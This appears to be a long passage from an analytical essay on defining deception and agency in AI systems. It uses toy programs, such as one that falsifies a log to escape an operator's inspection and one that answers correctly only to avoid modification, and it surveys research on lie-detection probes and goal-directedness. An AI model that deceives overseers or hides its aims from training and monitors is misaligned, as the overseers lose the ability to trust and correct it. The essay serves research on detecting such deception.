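- u and v each become 1 − ηg, so the second model multiplies by (1 − ηg)².

If ηg is 0.1, the first model now multiplies by 0.9 and the second by 0.81. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the original models' answers, however many they collected. A model's internal computation can therefore contain information about its future behaviour that its input-output function does not. One could still call the difference behavioural, but it appears only in the updated models.

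In another possible version of C, the check gives the same result on any input, on any host and after any retraining that anyone will carry out. The model's reasons would then make no difference to what anyone experiences. Someone who faults this version would have to think that a bad motive matters in itself, much as someone may object to a program that tortures a simulated person and outputs 0.

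### Finding out what the reasons are

To apply a definition that uses a model's reasons, somebody has to infer those reasons. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers can't yet test whether a method does this reliably for deception. A test needs examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack clear examples of the important cases, which are strategic: the AI systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

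Much misleading behaviour has simpler explanations. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines to go out when it doesn't need to may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, or it may understand what its owner will think. How the dog behaves when its owner is plainly sceptical gives some evidence of which explanation is right, for the same reason that Amy's knowledge does.

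Role-play can make these definitions harder to apply to language models. In one example, a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a US Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asked whether there had been a breach. The model falsely assured him that everything was secure, but its reply included stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt had probably changed its belief about its own identity, in which case the false claim was honest.

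One way around these problems is to train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. Smith and colleagues reply that someone must still check whether the model holds the belief, which is much the same problem. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) seriously attempted this check in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but says it has no information about her gender.

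Cooney and colleagues then compared four lie detectors. Three used the models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) or the probabilities of their answers. When prompts had told ordinary models to lie, these three had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest statements. On the specially trained models, they fell to between 0.50 (no better than guessing) and 0.65. The fourth, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They acknowledge that this is circular, since anyone who shows that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected a lie.

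An earlier post by Anthropic explains why researchers hoped to detect deception from activations. If a deceptive model can't avoid "thinking" about deception, its activations may show this whatever it outputs. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent, encouraging results for a narrower target. It looks only for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, and doesn't consider intent. The researchers trained probes, classifiers that read activations, on a collection of 163,016 transcripts. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. Without the written reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe given one lie and one honest denial would rank the lie as more suspicious 99.5% of the time.

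On the same measure, where guessing scores 50%, the probe scored above 90% for five of eight models with hidden goals, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Cooney and colleagues, which are balanced accuracies and depend on a cut-off. The figures here measure how often a lie ranks above an honest statement, which requires no cut-off. Asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" is much simpler and worked about as well, with a median of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%, so the probes may reveal little that a careful question would not.

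One of the eight models promotes a fictional cloud company, but only to enterprise customers, and denies this to everyone. With the cut-off set to allow 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, a probe used in one context could miss a motive that appears only in another.

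C never knowingly states a falsehood, so even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would find none. An investigator would have to ask C about its other aim, but C can answer only 0 or 1.

### Parts of the circuit that training never used

*Training Trace Priors* tries to avoid reading a model's reasons. It argues that a deceptive model needs some machinery to decide when to misbehave, and that this machinery must stay inactive during training, or the loss would rise and training would select a different model. The post therefore proposes a prior (an initial preference for some circuits over others) that penalises gates whose output hardly varies on the training inputs. *training trace priors and speed priors* gives the simplest case, a gate that always outputs "false" in training and "true" in deployment.

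One version scores a gate by its entropy. If the gate outputs 1 on a fraction p of the training inputs, its entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This value is 1 when the outputs are evenly split and 0 when the gate's output never changes. An even split is a bad target for a model that must handle rare events, so the post recommends a milder rule that only requires each gate to have produced each output some minimum number of times.

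How the prior treats program B depends on B's wiring. B can be built with a gate that detects the input 3, followed by a gate that flips the answer when the detector fires. On the tested inputs 0, 1 and 2, the detector always outputs 0, so the prior penalises it. But a single gate that outputs 1 only when the last binary digit is 1 and the first is 0 computes the same function. It outputs 0, 1 and 0 on the tests, with an entropy of about 0.92, and still gets 3 wrong. A commenter makes a similar point about an addition program that is given larger numbers after training. The old algorithm may handle the new inputs, and misbehaviour could likewise arise without any unused machinery.

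A larger circuit can also use different gates in different runs to check whether the model is in deployment. This can happen if the model works like an interpreter, which runs a program written in some internal language. Another commenter describes a circuit paired with its mirror image, in which a random choice decides which half does the computation, so that every gate is active exactly half the time. The post's author agrees that this works, though it doubles the circuit's size, and estimates that the current proposals provide only "a few bits" of pressure against deception.

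The prior does better on C. C's check gives the same result on every input, so a gate that carries that result never changes and incurs the penalty, even though no test of C's answers could reveal the check. A harmless safety check that never fired would incur the same penalty.

D is a problem for the argument. The steps that falsify its log run on every input, during and after training, and the loss does not rise, because it scores only the answers. In the discussion, the author says that there can be no deception without hidden behaviours, suitably defined. For D to fit that claim, "hidden" would have to include behaviour that anyone could detect by checking the log against the machine, but that the loss does not measure.

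### The five programs

Definitions that use the model's reasons can classify one program as deceptive and another as not deceptive even when both compute the same function, but several of these classifications depend on details that the original descriptions of the programs don't specify.

| Program | Deceptively aligned? | Deceit, as Shkolnikov defines it? | Intent aligned, in Christiano's sense? |
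|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Too simple for the question to mean much |
| B | Only if it behaves well on 0, 1 and 2 to avoid modification | Only if it gives the wrong answer in order to mislead | Depends on why it errs |
| C | Yes, if it answers correctly to avoid modification | No, since it misrepresents nothing in its answers or log | No |
| D | Only if it also hides another objective from training | Yes, if it writes "idle" to mislead the operator for some objective | No, on the same condition |
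| E | No | No | Too simple for the question to mean much |

C and D have different faults. C can be deceptively aligned without stating a falsehood. D can deceive its operator even if none of its goals concern whether training modifies it.

Classifying D as deceptive assumes that it computes what the operator will believe. If only selection explains its log-writing steps, its instructions may be identical to E's, and no probe or circuit analysis could distinguish the two programs. A definition based on reasons inside the computation must then classify both as not deceptive, even though D exists because its log misled someone.

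## Definitions that require someone to be misled

Programs D and E may have identical instructions, but with either one, an operator reads "idle" and believes that the machine did nothing. Some definitions of deception start from this false belief. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The version published in *Patterns* (Park and colleagues, 2024) specifies that the false beliefs are in others.

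This definition doesn't restrict how the false belief comes about, so a false log entry can count as deception just as a false answer can. That fits ordinary usage, in which a person can deceive someone without saying anything. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of Jude, who hides the last chocolate bar in his room so that Jessica will think there is none left in the house.

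D and E both systematically mislead the operator, since they do so on every run. The difference must lie in the words "in pursuit of". E's bug pursues nothing. D pursues something if it works out what the operator will believe, but it is less clear whether it does if it merely has steps that a selection process favoured.

Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors proposed a definition in 2023 with a formal test for this. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

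1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

"Intentionally" and "believes" have technical meanings here, which depend on a kind of diagram called a structural causal game.

### Structural causal games

A structural causal game shows what influences what in a situation where one or more agents make choices. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and the arrows never form a loop. The variables are of three types:

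- A chance variable gets its value from a fixed rule or probability, given the variables with arrows into it.
- A decision variable gets its value from an agent's choice. Arrows into it show what the agent can observe before choosing.
- A utility variable is a number that an agent tries to make as large as possible.

The agents are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them can do better by changing only their own policy.

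Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which it is, and either defends or retreats. T sees what S does but not how strong S is, and then either attacks or holds back. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or holding back against a strong one. S earns 2 if T holds back, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

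In one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending, because T holds back, but would get only 1 by retreating. Since S defends whether it is strong or weak, T can't learn anything about S's strength from seeing it defend, but holding back is still the right choice 90% of the time.

The test for intention compares S's policy with an alternative, such as the honest policy of retreating when weak. S intentionally causes an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make the alternative at least as good as S's policy. On average, S gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 by bluffing and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 by being honest. If T were certain to hold back, S would get 3 by being honest. S therefore has no reason to bluff except to make T hold back.

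Under the test for belief, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. T would attack S if it knew that S was weak, but not if it knew that S was strong. So when T doesn't attack, it believes that S is strong, which is false if S is weak. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so by this test it doesn't believe that it is strong. A weak S that defends therefore meets all three conditions.

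### Two diagrams for program D

To apply the conditions to D, let T be the operator and let φ be "the machine was idle". Suppose the machine runs in one hour out of ten, and the host itself writes "idle" in the other nine. The operator inspects the machine only if the log reads "ran". Suppose D earns 1 for a right answer and another 1 if the operator leaves the machine alone. The operator's utility depends on inspecting the machine after a run and not wasting time on it when it was idle.

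In the diagrams, square brackets mark decisions and curly brackets mark utilities. In the first diagram, the log line is a by-product of running the program.

```
input number → [D's answer] → {D's utility}

machine ran? → log line → [operator's choice] → {D's utility}

machine ran? → {operator's utility} ← [operator's choice]
```

In the second diagram, D chooses a log entry as well as an answer.

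```
input number → [D's answer and log entry] → {D's utility}

[D's answer and log entry] → log line → [operator's choice] → {D's utility}

machine ran? → log line

machine ran? → {operator's utility} ← [operator's choice]
```

In both diagrams, D runs, the log reads "idle", and the operator leaves the machine alone, as they would if they had seen that it was idle. The operator therefore falsely believes that the machine is idle. D doesn't share this belief, since its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the machine is idle. The second and third conditions hold in both diagrams, so whether D is deceptive depends on intention.

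In the first diagram, D's decision can't influence the operator, because every answer leads to the same log line. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that under Ward's definition an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome it can't influence, so D deceives nobody. In the second diagram, D earns 2 by writing "idle" and 1 by writing "ran". If the operator were certain to leave the machine alone, "ran" would also earn 2. D therefore writes "idle" to influence the operator, which is deception.

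The log line doesn't have to be a decision to be an intended outcome. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a closely related definition of intention and prove that, in models with a single decision, an intended outcome must lie on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. The outcome can be any variable on that path. Their result covers D if we hold the operator's policy fixed. The log line is a chance variable in both diagrams, and in the second it has an arrow from something that D decides.

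Whether D deceives the operator therefore depends on whether the modeller draws that arrow. Sahbane and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By that criterion, the case for treating D's entry as a decision is stronger if D stops writing "idle" when the operator has watched the machine run.

Sahbane and colleagues built a "shield" that, during training, accepts a better-scoring policy only if a check finds no deception. In the war game, training with it produced the best honest policy. The check goes through every possible combination of chance events, but it can only use variables and arrows that are in the diagram, so a shield built on the first diagram would approve D.

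### A bug and a hidden aim

E does not meet the first condition even if the modeller draws its log entry as a decision. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it. Similarly, E would write the same entry even if the operator were certain to leave the machine alone, so it doesn't intend to bring that about.

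Unlike Bob, who knows about the car, E has no information about the operator. Imagine a more capable version of E that notices its bug, foresees the operator's mistake and does nothing because it doesn't care. This isn't deception under Ward's definition either. Some legal accounts of intent also include side effects that are almost certain. Under these accounts, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the people on board. By that standard, the indifferent version of E might well count as deceptive.

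C never states a falsehood, so it is hard to find the false belief that these definitions require. The best candidate is the developers' belief that C's only aim is to compute remainders. Suppose C answers correctly so that the developers will keep it, and would answer wrongly if they were certain to keep it anyway. Then C intentionally causes their decision to keep it.

Whether C deceives the developers depends partly on what they would do if they learned of its other aim, so the same program could deceive one company and not another. If they would discard C, then keeping it shows that they believe it has no such aim, and C deceives them. If they would keep any program with a perfect score, their decision doesn't depend on C's aims, so by Ward's test they have no belief about those aims and C can't deceive them about its aims.

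The developers might also have assumed that C was harmless before it gave any answers. The conditions, as Sahbane and colleagues restate them, don't require C to have caused the false belief. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* also allows for deception that maintains a false belief someone would otherwise have dropped. C's right answers could do this, since a wrong one might have made the developers look more closely.

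### Whether the definition is behavioural

Sahbane and colleagues write that Ward's definitions of belief, intention and deception refer only to behaviour. Starace and colleagues agree, and call the definition of deception "behavioral rather than mentalistic". They propose four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and use the definition to decide which research the scheme covers. They favour it because evaluators can apply it by changing a system's inputs and observing the result, without access to its internal representations.

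The definition's conditions mention belief and intention, but both terms refer to what an agent would do in altered circumstances, so the definition is behavioural in one sense. Applying it still requires more than applying the input-output definitions, because someone has to decide what the agent can influence and, for one version of the intention test, what it values.

In that version, which Ward and colleagues call subjective intention, the diagram represents the world as the agent understands it. They use an old philosophical example about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

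In the other version, behavioural intention, the diagram represents the world as it is. The tester fixes an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy however the tester changes the world, and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly better result.

C doesn't satisfy the first assumption. If the developers guaranteed never to modify it, C couldn't find out and would go on answering correctly. The behavioural test would therefore detect no intention to influence the developers in C or in A. The subjective test could detect one in C, but only if someone knew how C represents its situation and what it values.

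Tests on GPT-4 show a similar problem in a real model. In one, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

In another demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it taught the user unintentionally. Or it may have known all along, and the new wording led it to give more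 weight to avoiding harm. GPT-4's answers fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires an assumption about what it "knew".

Starace and colleagues are therefore right that evaluators can run the test without inspecting the model's internals. But as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, the result is reliable only if the evaluators' diagram matches the agent's own understanding.

Starace and colleagues also assess intent by design, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. This excludes E's bug. They have human developers in mind, but if selection also counts as design, D is deceptive even if it calculates nothing about the operator, since its log-writing steps exist only because they misled someone. The test would then classify D and E differently because of their histories, even when their instructions are identical.

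### Benefit instead of intention

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, leave intention out. Their definition comes from the study of animal signals, where a signal can mislead a predator without anyone supposing that the animal planned it. A system's signal is deceptive if:

- the receiver acts in a way that benefits the system, or could benefit it;
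- the action is rational, given what the receiver believes;
- the receiver's belief conflicts with the system's own.

To apply the third condition, someone still has to determine what the system believes. If E has no beliefs, it can't meet the condition. If the fact that the program is running counts as a sort of belief, E may meet all three. The operator reads "idle" and reasonably leaves the machine alone. The survey treats continued use as a benefit to a model, so being left alone could benefit E.

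Chen and colleagues also need to distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model makes things up without any strategy. They look for three signs that a false signal is strategic: it becomes more likely as its benefit to the system grows, it recurs reliably in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does. E's log entry recurs and changes what the operator does, but it wouldn't become more common if it benefited E more. D's log entry would become more common if it benefited D more, either because D calculates the benefit or because selection favours versions that benefit more.

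The survey's category of "internal process deception" would cover C's hidden check only if the check misled someone. The category includes cases where a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, and cases where a model exploits a flaw in its training score. "Internal" describes where the misleading process originates, and these cases still involve someone outside the model. In one example, a robot hand learned to block a camera so that it seemed to have grasped an object. According to the survey, the deception occurs when developers see the high score and conclude that the robot has learned the task. D's false log entry fits better in another category, "goal-environment deception", which includes manipulating a system's surroundings to escape oversight.

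### When nobody reads the log

Suppose the operator reads the log on Monday and is on holiday on Tuesday. D runs exactly the same way on both days, but on Tuesday it misleads nobody, so under Ward's conditions it deceives the operator only on Monday.

Some people in forum discussions about AI safety accept this kind of result and go further, suggesting that deception is a property of the deceived person more than of the deceiver, or that it is a property of the AI and its environment together. In a complicated environment, an AI might use an existing service that gets it what it wants by misleading people, without ever considering how the service works. Someone who examined only the AI might find nothing that looked like a plan to deceive.

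Others object that requiring someone to be misled is too strict, because it excludes every attempt at deception that people catch in time. They focus on whether the AI tries to deceive people, since a more capable model that tries will probably succeed eventually. On this view, an AI will deceive people if it has some goal, deception is a good way to achieve it, and nothing stops the AI from finding and carrying out that strategy. Only the second condition concerns the environment, and researchers can create it in a simple test. Supporters of the stricter definition reply that simple tests provide some evidence, but that the risk also depends on how capable the AI is and how many ways the environment gives it to mislead people.

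The objection seems right for someone deciding whether to deploy D, because they need to know what D will do when the operator returns, and the office being empty on Tuesday is little evidence of that. Subjective intention can cover failed attempts, because if D expects the operator to read the log, it intends to influence the operator on Tuesday too. But for someone investigating an incident, it matters whether anybody was misled, even if no program tried to mislead them.

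Finding out whether a system is trying to mislead someone involves examining its internal states. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) list several unresolved questions about detecting deception from inside a model: what lying and deception are, whether the most advanced models have the cognitive states these require, how researchers could identify such states, and how kinds of deception differ ethically. They also discuss what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another, such as cats rather than cat-shaped things.

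The same question could arise for D if investigators found a number inside it that rises whenever the operator is about to leave the machine alone. The number might represent what the operator believes, what the operator will do, or only the wording of the log. D could use any of these to get left alone, but only the first would show that D takes the operator's beliefs into account.

### Verdicts on the five programs

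| Program | Possible false belief | Deceptive under Ward's conditions? | Deceptive under Chen and colleagues' definition, with their signs of strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No | No |
| B | That 3 leaves remainder 0, or that B is always right | Only if it answers in order to influence someone | Only if the mistaken belief reliably benefits B |
| C | That C has no other aim | Yes, if it answers correctly in order to be kept, and the developers would discard it if they knew its aim | Yes, if their trust benefits C and it answers correctly for that reason |
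| D | That the machine was idle | Yes, if its log entry counts as a decision made to influence the operator | Yes, if being left alone benefits D |
| E | That the machine was idle | No | No, because the entry doesn't depend on any benefit |

B's wrong answer can mislead a user only if somebody asks about 3 and relies on the result. But because B passed their tests, the testers may believe that it is right on every input. If B passes so that they will approve it, it may deceive them with right answers, as C does. If B simply has a mistake in its instructions, the testers have misled themselves.

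## Whether agency can be read from behaviour

Ward's conditions for deception apply only to agents, so anyone applying them to program D must first decide whether D is an agent. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a system's behaviour is enough to settle this. Others think it also depends on the system's internal computation, history or hardware.

### The intentional stance and the table machine

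The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that people can predict the same system in different ways. They can take the physical stance and work from the laws of physics and what the system is made of, or take the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent that chooses its actions based on its beliefs and desires. In his view, we have good reason to call something an agent when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

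Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply this to a falling stone. Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is the opposite case. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that it wants to win at Go takes only a few words. The intentional stance therefore suits the network even if it doesn't search internally in the way Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer.

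Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that behaviour isn't enough. His target is the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator types. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A typed conversation of limited length, say an hour, can go in only finitely many ways.
2. Programmers could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
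3. A machine could store the list. Each time the interrogator typed something, it would find a stored conversation that began with everything typed so far, and print the next line.
4. For that hour, the machine would have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything.
5. But it only matches strings and prints them. Any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.
6. So a system can have the capacity without being intelligent, and intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

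A similar argument applies to agency if the table lists the actions that an agent with certain goals would take.

A behaviourist can accept steps 1 to 4 and reject step 5, replying that the machine is intelligent and seems otherwise only because we picture a small table, when the real one would be enormous. If the interrogator had just 1,000 things to say at each of 30 turns, the table would have to cover 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Since nobody could build the machine, sensible conversation remains excellent evidence that a speaker is doing something more sophisticated than looking up replies in a table.

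Block answers that a claim about what intelligence is must hold for all possible machines, including ones nobody could build. This seems right. The size of the table shows that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, but not that intelligence consists in behaviour. The objection from size also fails in small cases, since anyone could write the four answers of program A, or everything a thermostat does, on a scrap of paper.

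### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y, and then compares two families of hypotheses. A device hypothesis, d, directly specifies how likely each output is, given what has happened so far. An agent hypothesis specifies a utility function, u, which scores outcomes. It predicts that the system will usually take the best action according to u, but will take some other action with probability ε. Every hypothesis has a weight w, and each family's prediction is a weighted average:

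M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u π_u(y | x)

Here π_u is the prediction made from u, averaged over the possible values of ε. If the observer starts out thinking that the two families are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that it wanted to reach one of the balloons, and the device hypotheses were that each move depended only on the previous move and what was directly in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. An agent was still far more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough,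 because few simple rules would have got it there.

These probabilities depend on which hypotheses the observer includes and how much weight each one has. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result subjective.

### Whether the policy would have adapted

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the calculation of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so it might classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Such a rock is very good at stopping water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose the criterion that Sahbane and colleagues use: an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

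In their example, a mouse stands between two squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenters then change the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that has time to learn this will start choosing left.

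The formal test gives every variable V a partner Ṽ, called its mechanism, which fixes how V depends on the variables that directly influence it. The mechanism of the mouse's choice, D, is its policy, D̃. The test classes D as a decision and another variable, U, as its utility if:

- D̃ responds to a change in Ũ even after the experimenters have cut every effect of U on other variables;
- D̃ stops responding once they have cut every effect of D on other variables.

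These conditions show that the mouse values the cheese but not its own position. If the experimenters make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer adapts to changes in the ice. If its choice has no effect on anything, it has no reason to adapt to changes in the cheese's location.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the test finds exactly the right decisions and utilities, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and can respond to every change the experimenters make. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the definition doesn't determine which variables are mechanisms. Someone can draw a diagram of the same mouse and cheese without mechanism variables, and then the test finds no agent.

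### How well a goal predicts the policy

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a score. They ask how much better an observer can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, U, than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n options, their measure comes to

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

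and the sum runs over all the options d′. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". E_π is the average over the situations s that arise and the actions d that the policy π takes in them, and π_β is the observer's prediction. If β is 0, the observer expects random choices, and if β is very large, the observer expects the best option almost every time. The maximum picks the β that predicts best, so the score doesn't penalise a system merely for being clumsy.

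Suppose a mouse on dry ground sees the cheese on its left or right equally often. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing has an average of log(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score if this result seems wrong.

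The score depends heavily on what the utility function U is about. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions, since a utility function can reward exactly the actions the policy takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative.

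### Two identical thermostats

Suppose two thermostats control identical rooms. Each turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so they have the same input-output function. An electrician wired one by hand. A learning algorithm produced the other by trying out rules and keeping the one that left the room comfortable, and then it stopped learning.

Orseau and colleagues describe a thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "if it is cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. One of their proposals weights a hypothesis by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. If the rule and the goal both predict the thermostat perfectly, and each carries nearly all the weight in its family, the odds in favour of an agent are 2^(ℓ_rule − ℓ_goal). With equal lengths, the probability of an agent is 50%.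 If the goal is 3 bits shorter, it is 8/9, or about 89%. The probability is the same for both thermostats because the calculation does not include how they were made.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish them either. Both score 0.69 if the room is cold half the time and is comfortable afterwards only when the thermostat responds correctly.

To apply Kenton and colleagues' test, suppose somebody replaces each heater with a cooler. Both thermostats now turn the cooler on when the room is cold. Neither adapts, so neither is an agent on its own. But the learning algorithm would have produced the opposite rule if it had trained with a cooler, so the trained thermostat and its training process together are an agent. The same is true of the other thermostat and its electrician, if the electrician would have wired it differently for a cooler. If the electrician had connected the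 wires at random and happened to get them right, nothing would have adapted, so even the thermostat and electrician together would not be an agent.

| Account | Wired for its purpose | Wired at random | Learned, then fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Borderline | Borderline |
| MacDermott and colleagues, target: a comfortable room | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Kenton and colleagues, thermostat alone | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
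| Kenton and colleagues, with the process that made it | Agent | Not an agent | Agent |

Kenton and colleagues' account implies that the input-output function of a finished thermostat isn't enough to determine whether the thermostat and its maker form an agent. They say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Block similarly remarks that the intelligence in the table machine's replies belongs to its programmers.

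But the test doesn't fully vindicate Block, because a large enough table can adapt. If the interrogator tells the machine that every polite reply will now cost somebody money, it will print what a sensible person would say next, because the table has an entry for that input. Similarly, a language model with fixed parameters may change what it does when its prompt describes a change in the world. So a fixed policy fails the test only when its input can't include information about the change.

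### Measurements on language models

A model that performs badly may lack either the goal or the ability to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with the formula

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from random choices, and R* is the score it would get if it made full use of its relevant capabilities. If random choices score 10, and a model could score 18 but scores 14, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

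They estimated R* by testing the parts of each task separately. One task was to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because the models took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural and internal evidence. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move through grids towards a goal square, and measured how often it chose the best available move. It did so 97.3% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 78.7% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. On grids without obstacles it did so 100% of the time, compared with 66.6% in mazes.

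In one version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys usually help in games. It is hard to tell from the moves alone whether the model briefly had another goal or was only distracted.

They then trained classifiers to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests many mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal, which a record of moves can't show.

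The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Because there are only four possible moves, some wrong moves will fit a wrong map by luck. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed ones (about 87% against 82.5%), perhaps because each reconstruction reduced a blurred location to a single square. The model's choices also did not change when the researchers altered activations in a single layer at the positions the classifiers had read. The classifiers may have detected information that was present in the model but not being used at that point.

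### Whether the hardware matters

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that even the right algorithm wouldn't make a digital system an agent with real motives. On this account, a desire is part of what makes a system produce action from within. In living things, random physical fluctuations help to generate action, and the physical process and the thinking are inseparable. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations, because a program would fail if they kept changing its bits. Kiefer compares the computer to a sign made of burning letters, whose message has nothing to do with how fire spreads. Kiefer concludes that a simulated agent has no motivation of its own, and that AI systems are therefore less likely to become successful schemers.

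One objection is based on adaptation. If a living mouse and a digital one behave identically, and both change their behaviour when experimenters move the cheese or alter the ice, both count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' test. Kiefer might reply that only the living mouse cares about the cheese, but it isn't clear why agency, as opposed to feeling, should require caring. A digital system that reliably adapts to keep its operators away could be dangerous whether or not it cares about anything.

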